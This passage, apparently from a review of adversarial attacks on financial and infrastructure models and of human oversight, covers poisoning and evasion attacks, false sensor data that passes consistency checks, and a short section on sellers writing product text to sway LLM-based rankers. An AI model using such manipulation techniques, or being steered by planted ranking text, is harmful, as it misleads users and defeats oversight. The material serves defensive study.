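The benchmark leaves open how well XGBoost, the kind of model that many banks use, withstands the third and most realistic protocol, because that protocol relies on an attack that doesn't work on XGBoost. The results for XGBoost come mainly from a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, and the researchers ran it only under the first two protocols. On the online payments, the neural network ranked first of the three models without rules and last after filtering. But its filtered score of 0.432 is practically the same as its score on unaltered payments, so its last place mostly reflects ordinary accuracy.

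Testing a model against one attack is not enough to show how well it withstands altered inputs. On the card payment data, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under the main black-box attack but 0.002 under another, which the researchers ran as a partial check.

The next table compares defences by their PR-AUC under attack. The card payments have no rules, so their row uses the first protocol. The other rows use the third protocol with frozen fields.

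| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data. It helped on all three datasets that have rules. On the loan data, the defended model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did on unaltered loans. But Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of alteration at the same budget, so the defence may do worse against other attacks.

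Input validation here means trimming any value more than three standard deviations from the average. The attack moved each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely pushed a value past that limit. Trimming even lowered the score on the online and simulated payments, perhaps because extreme values are a sign of fraud. The ensemble did best on the card payments but worst on two of the other datasets, so averaging several models is not a reliable defence either.

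A stronger defence would be a certified guarantee, a proof that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the result. According to *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), such proofs often scale poorly to large tables that mix different kinds of fields, which limits their use in finance.

Some defences work outside the model. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks leave out borrowers' incentives and lenders' verification procedures. A lender that asks for payslips makes it much harder for borrowers to misstate their income, which has a similar effect to preventing the benchmark's attacks from changing the income field.

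### When an average hides the worst attack

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show how much a single robustness score depends on how researchers calculate it. Their tool, AURORA, subtracts the average of three failure measures from 100 and gives less weight to failures caused by unrealistic records. They used it on a network intrusion detection model that was 99.3% accurate on the 1,000 unaltered records in the test.

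The model scored an average of 65, or "robust", against attacks that respect the format of the data. That average included one attack that cut the model's accuracy to 11.3% and another that didn't change any predictions. Based on only the most effective attack for each goal, the score was 13, or "not robust".

The model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case against the original attacks, most of which researchers had designed for images. Those attacks also fooled the model often, but with impossible records that the tool almost completely discounted. The higher score therefore reflects unsuitable tests, and a company that looked only at the score could easily conclude that its model was safe.

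### Tabular foundation models

Studies of tabular foundation models seem to reach conflicting conclusions. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran a white-box attack on models trained or prompted with Lending Club data, keeping the altered records valid. They measured robust accuracy, which in their study is the share of positive cases a model still identifies after the alteration.

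| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 8.5% |
| TabICL | 10.2% |
| STG, the most robust specialised model | 52.6% |
| STG with adversarial training | 81.5% |

The researchers also adapted adversarial training to foundation models by gradually replacing the example rows with altered ones, without changing the model. This raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, still far below the best specialised model. These percentages aren't comparable with the Lending Club results above, because Djilani and colleagues used a different measure and a budget of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

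By contrast, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN had a higher average score than XGBoost under all nine conditions it tested on 49 datasets. TabPFN led by 0.854 to 0.828 on clean data and by 0.756 to 0.737 in the most damaging condition. But TabPFN started with the higher score, and its loss in that condition was about the same as XGBoost's (0.098 versus 0.091). The conditions also include general disturbances such as extra columns of noise, whereas Djilani and colleagues searched for a change to each record that would make the model fail. The 2026 results give a bank some reassurance about messy data, but a bank that expects fraudsters needs tests like those of Djilani and colleagues.

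Whoever supplies a foundation model's example rows can influence its results, because those rows affect every prediction. Older models don't share this weakness in the same form. Nassiri's team put an artificial marker and a false "harmless" label on 10 of 2,000 example rows. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of the malicious traffic with that marker as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. Both models remained almost perfectly accurate on ordinary traffic, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the problem.

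The effect depended on false data. When the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows to include, favouring those that most resembled the opposite class, accuracy did not systematically fall. Attackers might find a more harmful way to choose rows, but the result is a reason for companies to control who can add or relabel example rows and to record where each one came from.

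### How physics limits false sensor readings

In a water plant, the laws of physics restrict false readings much as the payment formula restricts false loan records. For a tank with straight sides, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, use the conservation of mass:

area × rate of change of the level = total inflow − total outflow

If a tank has a base of 10 square metres, takes in 5 cubic metres of water an hour and lets out 3, its level must rise by 20 centimetres an hour. Someone who controls only the level gauge can't hide the rise, because a reading that shows no change would contradict the flow meters. If they also control a flow meter, they can make the readings agree.

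Rules based on a plant's measurements can detect only attacks that affect those measurements. Nijsse and colleagues derived rules automatically from records of normal operation and tested them on 35 attacks in the SWaT data. Five rules detected 12 of the attacks, and nine rules detected 20. The others did not break the relationships that the rules covered.

Power grids use a more general check. A control centre has more measurements than it strictly needs, so it looks for the state of the grid that best fits all of them and then calculates how much disagreement remains. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, write this remainder, called the residual, as

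r(z) = min over x of (z − h(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (z − h(x))

Here z is the list of measurements, x a possible state of the grid, and h(x) the measurements this state would produce. R describes the normal noise of the meters, so a difference between z and h(x) counts for more when it comes from an accurate meter. If r(z) exceeds a threshold, the system flags the data as bad.

One broken meter usually raises the residual because its reading is inconsistent with the others. But the check tests only whether the readings are consistent, so false readings pass if together they describe a possible state of the grid. Xiao and Weng demonstrate this on simulated grids with 14 to 200 nodes and find that an attacker doesn't need a detailed model of the grid. Detectors that learn normal relationships from data have the same limit if they also test only consistency.

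A better algorithm can still help somewhat. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) proposes tracking combinations of readings that normally hardly vary, where small falsifications can pass for noise. But no consistency check can rule out false data that fits every reading it receives. A few meters with their own protected connection to the control centre would make such data harder to construct, since an attacker couldn't change those meters' readings to match.

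How much does a physical law reduce the damage, then? Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, measured this with six years of data from Melbourne's pedestrian counters. People don't appear or vanish at a street junction, apart from those who enter or leave buildings and stations, so the flows in and out must roughly balance. The researchers estimated the worst distortion of the city's pedestrian flows that an attacker could cause without raising an alarm, with and without this rule. They call the relative reduction the attack margin:

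attack margin = 1 − (worst distortion with the rule / worst distortion without it)

The margin was 0.54 when the attacker controlled one counter, so the rule cut the damage by a little more than half. It fell to 0.19 when the attacker controlled a third of the counters. Replacing the street map with one based only on distances reduced the margin to 0.09, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the balance of flows rather than from comparing nearby counters. These figures are estimates, because the researchers searched for the worst attack and may not have found it. Still, the rule helped noticeably even though counters covered only 1.18% of the walkable street segments.

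### Keeping false data out of training

Nijsse's team designed their rules mainly to prevent data poisoning. Attacks on any one water plant are rare, so several plants may want to train a shared detector. With federated learning, each plant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. This protects commercial secrets, but it also means the server can't check whether a plant trained on false data. A compromised plant could therefore train the shared detector to classify an attack as normal.

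The usual defence compares the plants' updates and discounts the unusual ones. But honest plants have different equipment and routines, so their updates also differ, and a harmful update can go unnoticed. Nijsse and colleagues instead require each plant to prove cryptographically that its training data satisfy the physical rules, which it can do without revealing the data.

In the tests, 3 of 10 plants were compromised and their operators knew the rules. With nine rules, the check restored 78% of the recall that the detector had lost to poisoning (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). It rejected none of 25 sets of honest data. The check assumes that each plant trains on the same data it submitted, so a plant that submitted honest data and trained on something else would evade it.

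### Training a controller on false readings

False readings can also make a controller take harmful actions. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) tested a learned controller on a simulated distribution grid with 123 nodes and 20 solar installations. Each hour, it adjusted batteries, solar inverters and other equipment to keep voltages within 5% of their normal value. With unaltered readings, the ordinary controller had 650 violations of this limit over 50 simulated days.

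| Training | Violations under the weaker attack | Violations under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Adversarial, with the weaker attack | 0 | 257 |
| Adversarial, with the stronger attack | 0 | 0 |

Training against the stronger attack protected the controller from both attacks, while training against the weaker one left it partly vulnerable. In normal operation, with unaltered readings, both adversarially trained controllers scored slightly better than the ordinary one on a measure that combines voltage, power losses and wear on equipment.

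Some of the improvement probably has little to do with resisting attacks. The controller trained against the stronger attack had no violations even under attack, whereas the ordinary one had 650 with unaltered readings. The attack-trained controller may have learned to control the grid better because the altered readings exposed it to more varied situations. A fairer comparison would include a controller trained in equally varied conditions without an attacker.

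The false readings were also large, differing from the truth by up to 10% of the normal voltage, twice the permitted deviation. A check against neighbouring meters might therefore have caught many of them. Chung and Zhang don't combine the two defences, but a real grid would need both, since false readings can mislead a safety shield too.

### Fake accounts and coordinated engagement

People who manipulate rankings rarely need to alter existing records, because they can add new ones. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes a recommender's data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A 1 means the user bought, viewed or liked the item, and a 0 means it's unknown whether they would. Manipulators add fake users as extra rows, which the recommender can't readily distinguish from real ones.

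In coordinated engagement, the people running a group of accounts agree to react to the same posts. This is harder to define than the use of fake accounts, because the accounts can belong to real people, and a fan club or political campaign may do much the same openly. If a ranking model uses recent reactions, the posts can rise immediately. The reactions may then become training data, which makes the manipulation data poisoning as well. On a system that retrains daily, as LinkedIn's does, this can happen overnight.

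*IndirectAD* (2025) reports that fake profiles equal to as little as 0.05% of users, or 500 accounts on a platform with a million users, could make a chosen item appear more often. The tests used four public datasets and three recommender models, not a live platform, so they left out the checks a company makes when somebody opens an account and any later action by its staff. The results therefore don't show that 500 accounts would be enough to manipulate a real feed.

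Fake accounts, like fraud, are rare enough that most alerts are false. If 500 of a million accounts are fake, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 450 of them and flag 9,995 honest ones. Suspending every flagged account would punish about 22 honest users for each fake account caught.

Catching 450 accounts would still help a great deal, because the remaining 50 would make up only 0.005% of users, a tenth of the smallest share mentioned above. The company could get much of this benefit without suspending anyone by giving suspicious accounts less weight in its rankings and training data. An honest user flagged by the detector would lose a little influence over other people's feeds and would probably never notice. The company could save suspensions for groups of accounts that repeatedly act together, since a pattern across many accounts is stronger evidence than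 one account's odd behaviour. The operators could open more accounts, so the company would have to keep checking.

### Text written to sway a language model

Some search and shopping services now use a large language model to rank results. The model's input includes the user's query and the text of each result, so sellers control part of it through their product descriptions. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) found that short, plausible additions to a product's text could raise its position. The tests used open-source models rather than a commercial shopping service, so they don't measure how often this works in practice.

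A gibberish filter would catch crude attempts at manipulation, but the defence also has to handle fluent text, because sellers want shoppers to read their descriptions too. Honest advertising also tries to persuade, so it's hard to say where manipulation begins.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) assumes an attacker who can rewrite only their own listing and doesn't know what defence the platform uses. The platform sees the query and all the candidates, usually ten, and can move a listing down the ranking. The paper's goals for the platform are to stop manipulation, leave honest listings alone, and link every intervention to a particular listing and reason, so that the platform can notify the seller and the seller can appeal.

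The last aim rules out some otherwise attractive defences. A platform could have another model rewrite all ten descriptions in the same neutral style. This might remove some of the manipulation, but it would also affect honest sellers, and nobody could tell which listing had caused the problem. The platform could instead base more of the ranking on facts that the seller can't write, such as delivery records and verified returns. The online payments in the fraud benchmark were hard to manipulate for the same reason. Using customer ratings, however, would bring back the problem of fake accounts.

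### How to report a robustness claim

A statement such as "the model is 90% robust" is almost meaningless on its own. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting PR-AUC with and without the attack, along with the share of altered records that are valid, the number that are both valid and successful, and the share of successful alterations that are valid. On the loan data, PR-AUC under attack was 0.105 both without any rules and with all of them, so the last three measures were needed to show whether the successful records were ones a lender might actually receive.

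A claim should also state which fields the attacker could change and by how much, what they knew about the model, and whether they knew about the defence. It should give the result of the most effective attack as well as the average, and compare it with random changes of the same size. An invented report on a loan model could read like this:

We tested the model on past loan applications, not live ones. Of 1,000 loans that later defaulted, it flagged 600. We then altered the stated income, loan amount and loan purpose, changing income and amount by at most 10% in either direction and keeping every record valid. Under the strongest of four attacks, by someone who knew the model and its defences, the model flagged 450. With random changes of the same size, it flagged 590.

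Deliberate changes hid 150 of the 600 defaults that the model would otherwise have caught, while random errors would have hidden only about 10. At an average loss of $4,000 per loan, a lender would lose $600,000 per 1,000 defaults if all 150 applicants exploited this weakness. The lender could compare that upper limit with the cost of checking payslips.

The 10% limit is the least certain part of such a claim. Misstating an income by 50% takes the same effort as misstating it by 10%, and the risk that somebody will check is what deters applicants. Zeng and colleagues make a similar point about their own budget, which they call a stress test and not a model of what an attack costs. They want later tests to express the limit in money, including what the attacker spends and stands to gain.

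## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A lender that asks for payslips relies on an employee to notice what its model missed. Many organisations do this, and European law requires it for some systems. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A reviewer can be assigned all three tasks and still catch very few errors.

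### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a bank's model flags a €900 payment and an analyst has to decide whether to release it. If the analyst sees only the score and the features behind it, they can't tell that one of the features is wrong. They need independent information, such as the original account records or a phone call to the customer. They also need time to look at it and the skill to interpret it. HMRC thought its temporary workers lacked that skill.

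The analyst must also have the authority to overrule the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overruling it should not harm the analyst's career, which is difficult to ensure if managers judge staff by how many cases they close. It also recommends training reviewers on cases that the system got wrong. Finally, analysts can't learn from their mistakes unless someone tells them which of the payments they released were fraudulent.

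### How many alerts people can review

The imaginary fraud detector described earlier produced 11,513 alerts per million payments, of which 1,530 were correct. A reviewer who handles 100 alerts a day would need 115 working days to check them all. A bank would therefore need five or six reviewers if it processes a million payments a month, or 115 if it processes a million a day.

A reviewer who handles 100 alerts in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per alert, with some cases taking much longer. At that rate, a reviewer handles about 67 alerts a day. The six-minute figure is a guess, because the developers had no public source for it.

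The simulator also assumes that analysts recognise 85% of frauds where a criminal has taken over an account, but only 55% of those where a criminal has talked the customer into paying, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. The table applies these guesses to the 11,513 alerts, using the earlier costs of €5 for a false alarm and €95 for a missed fraud.

| | Frauds released | Legitimate payments refused | Cost |
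|---|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses every flagged payment | 0 | 9,983 | €49,900 |
| Analysts recognise 85% of frauds | 230 | 299 | €23,300 |
| Analysts recognise 55% of frauds | 689 | 299 | €66,900 |

Review spares almost all the legitimate customers in both cases. But in the last row, the frauds that analysts release cost more than the false alarms they prevent. With these numbers, analysts have to recognise about two thirds of the frauds for review to save money, even without counting their wages.

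### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. It can lead them to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook something the system didn't flag (an error of omission). Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't correct errors of omission.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers planted four types of error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. So if review software lets people accept a score with one click but requires a written reason to reject it, they will probably reject too few.

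*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice and could then change their answer. The study counted switches to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, and the rates in the two samples were 9.0% and 3.9%. Answering before seeing the advice may have kept these rates low. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

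Much of the older evidence comes from people with little reason to try hard. A review of experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker.

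### Accepting advice selectively

Experts may ignore good advice, or follow it only when it suits them. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

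About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

Participants followed the fair and generic models equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. The grades still influenced their choices. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians.

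Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic model more often when it matched their own preferences. Their data support this only weakly, because participants' preferences affected their choices about as much without a model as with either one. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests first, wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a model, and lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

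There is stronger evidence of selective acceptance from Kentucky, where judges received a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to research summarised by Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

Lee and colleagues also ran their own field experiment at a selective American university. They trained two models that predicted admission about equally well and scored each applicant from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Among applicants with different scores, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

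The researchers take this as a sign that officers relied on their own judgment. However, the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, and the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 1.1 percentage points, more than a quarter of that rate. Officers who ignored the scores would also have produced this result. Since admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, the experiment can't measure whether officers caught errors.

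### Call screeners who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child-welfare workers there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. It labels the riskiest calls "mandatory", which means a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

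For a time, a fault gave the model some wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of a family's real history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the model should have given. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They appear to have been right to do so, because social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations into calls scored too low, compared with 15% of the investigations into the others.

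Workers were less successful at catching errors when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of the mislabelled calls probably deserved an investigation anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of calls overall, but the nine-point difference is still small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could open the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. Newer staff who have always had a score might do worse. The study used past decisions, so it can't separate these two causes. Another limitation is that most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

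### Can requiring review make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, policies and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

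Green adds that requiring review does harm if the review doesn't work. The requirement makes a poor system seem safe enough to adopt, and it shifts the blame from the managers and suppliers who chose the system to the employee who used it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

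Green would replace these rules with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish its reasons and evidence that its staff can oversee it, then win public approval. Amsterdam did part of this with Smart Check, but it ran the live pilot despite the Participation Council's objections.

The Allegheny study is the main evidence against Green's first claim. Green acknowledges it but gives more weight to the many studies that point the other way. In those studies, people often had to improve on the predictions of a working model, whereas the Allegheny call screeners noticed that a broken model had missed facts in the records. People may be bad at improving predictions but good at noticing missing facts. Advance approval also can't prevent a fault that begins after the system is in use.

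Another reply is that better design could improve review. Green agrees and mentions promising results from asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem.

Green's argument about blame holds even if reviewers are fairly good, because they still don't choose the system or set their own workload. The argument about false security depends on how many errors reviewers catch, and an organisation that hasn't measured this has little basis for calling review a safeguard. It could do so by mixing 100 past cases known to have been scored wrongly into the normal queue and counting how many its staff correct.

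### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Many policies recommend explaining a model's output to reviewers, often by listing the features that raised or lowered the score most. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested three popular explanation methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed past transactions from a large online retailer whose model had scored them as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. About 15% were fraudulent. Analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

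Each row of the table covers 500 transactions. Lost revenue is the share of possible revenue, including estimated future sales, that wrong decisions cost the retailer.

| Analysts saw | Lost revenue | Average time | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38.4% |
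| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 29.9% |

The score made analysts faster but did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Most of the time saved came from passing fewer cases to senior colleagues, because the researchers added 600 seconds for each case passed on. Explanations slowed the analysts down again and did not improve their decisions. Explanations made of random features did about as well as real ones.

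The analysts nevertheless felt more confident when they had a real explanation. They were sure of their decision between 27% and 36% of the time, compared with 24% with the score alone. A company that only asked its analysts whether they liked the explanations would therefore have been misled.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier test with the same analysts, found that they became less accurate when they saw the score and that explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the transactions in the test were fraudulent, and it measured accuracy without considering the value of each transaction or the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms.

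The later test has limits too. It had only three analysts. They saw the data alone first, then the score, then each type of explanation in turn, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Each row includes only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught fewer frauds with explanations, and although the drop was not statistically significant, a real drop of that size would be serious.

### Deciding which cases go to which reviewer

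Since reviewers' time is limited, it matters which cases they get. The simplest approach is to send them the cases the model is least certain about, but people may also find those cases hardest. A method called learning to defer compares how likely the model and each reviewer are to be right about a case, and assigns the case accordingly.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add a limit on how many cases each reviewer can take. For a batch of cases, their method looks for the assignment with the largest total

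Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ × aᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that decision-maker j (a person or the model) gets case i right, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if case i goes to j and 0 otherwise. Every case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and no decision-maker may exceed their limit. In training, the method gives more weight to cases where errors cost more.

As an invented example, suppose that there are three alerts and that each of two reviewers has time for one.

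| Alert | Model | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible stolen card | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Possible scam | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Unusual new customer | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Reviewer A is the most accurate on every alert but can take only one. Giving A the stolen card, the alert A is most likely to get right, leads to at most 2.40 correct decisions on average (0.95 + 0.65 + 0.80). Giving A the scam, B the stolen card and the model the new customer leads to 2.60, because B is nearly as good as A at stolen cards but much worse at scams.

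Alves and colleagues tested their method on synthetic bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. The method needs only one analyst's opinion on each training case, whereas earlier methods for teams generally needed every analyst's. Across six scenarios, it performed about as well as the alternatives or significantly better, and it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

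Real teams might gain less. The simulated analysts' errors followed a formula based on each case's features, which a model can learn, but real analysts also get tired, improve and leave. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes learning each decision-maker's strengths as they work, within long-run workload limits. Any such method must also deal with selective labels, because the outcomes of refused payments are rarely recorded.

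The same gap makes it hard to decide which cases need no reviewer. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) concludes that old outcomes and current scores can't provide a useful guarantee if fraud may have changed since. A company also needs outcomes from a recent random sample, and it must state in advance how much change it assumes between the sample and the cases it wants to automate. In the study's tests, delayed outcomes sometimes ruled out automation that would otherwise have been possible.

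### Overseeing a feed

Reviewing individual decisions is impractical for a social media feed. If 100 million people each see 100 posts a day, the system makes 10 billion choices. At 100 choices per reviewer per day, checking them all would take 100 million reviewers. Most of the choices would also look harmless on their own, because the harm can come from repetition, such as showing someone 50 posts about dieting in a row.

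There is little research on this kind of oversight. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, note that people who oversee recommenders have mostly judged search results or the quality of the data. They warn that small mistakes at this stage can build up into a long series of poor recommendations. Their short position paper includes no experiment.

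Companies can instead review a random sample of whole feeds. If reviewers examine 1,000 feeds and find a serious problem in 5% of them, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. But a problem that affects one feed in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in such a sample. To find rare problems, companies would need larger samples from the people most at risk, such as teenagers.

Audits that compare groups can find problems that are invisible in any single feed. Kennedy and colleagues cite a review of Meta's content moderation, which found that Meta's systems proactively detected potentially rule-breaking posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, probably because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A moderator who checked Arabic posts one at a time could have corrected individual mistakes without discovering the disparity.

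People can also control the system's objectives by setting limits beforehand and checking the results afterwards, as they do with grid controls that act within seconds. Changing the weight a ranking system gives replies can reorder millions of feeds, but it is a single decision, so a few people have time to examine it properly. Someone outside the team responsible for engagement should have the power to reject such a change after a trial or reverse it later.

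## Who answers for errors in fraud detection and infrastructure?

The employee who approves a model's wrong decision rarely chose the model or set its threshold. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. When a bank wrongly freezes an account, accountability means that the customer gets an explanation, a correction and perhaps some money, and that a particular manager at the bank has to explain the failure to a regulator.

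### Finding out what happened

EU payments law requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer and, where possible, to give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind it. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. The rule does not apply where another law forbids disclosure, as money-laundering law often does. A bank that has reported a customer to the authorities is generally not allowed to reveal this, so someone with a frozen account can wait for weeks without learning why.

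American law gives shoppers less protection. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or say that they can ask for them, but this rule generally doesn't cover a card declined at the till. If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau. The applicant can dispute the report, and the bureau then usually has 30 days to investigate.

American welfare recipients have an older and stronger protection. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the government must offer them a hearing before it stops their payments. Six years later it ruled that disability benefits could be stopped before a hearing, partly because they don't depend on financial need. In Britain, HMRC suspended child benefit first and asked families for evidence afterwards.

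### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

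Article 22 probably does not apply to a single declined payment of €20, because the effect is not significant enough, but it may well apply to a refused loan. Most false declines therefore fall outside the article, even though nobody at the bank looks at them.

Buying a score from another company doesn't always take a decision outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had scored them. The agency gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't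 have to.

The same reasoning could cover a company that sells fraud scores, depending largely on how its customers use them. A bank whose analysts confirm 99% of a supplier's flags would struggle to show that it doesn't draw strongly on the scores. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul's experiment often ignored the model's grades, so they could show this much more easily.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which of their data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed if they had lived at the same address for two years.

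An explanation like that helps an honest customer, but a fraud detector's explanations would also help fraudsters. The court's ruling partly allows for this, because a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Britain has loosened its version of article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows automated decisions with significant effects, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. According to a guide by GLACIS, a company that sells AI compliance tools, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and a right to complain to the organisation itself followed on 19 June.

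The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses automated decisions in some areas. In an answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister promised that claimants would be told when such a decision may have affected them and how to request a human review. US federal law contains no comparable general right.

### Correction and compensation

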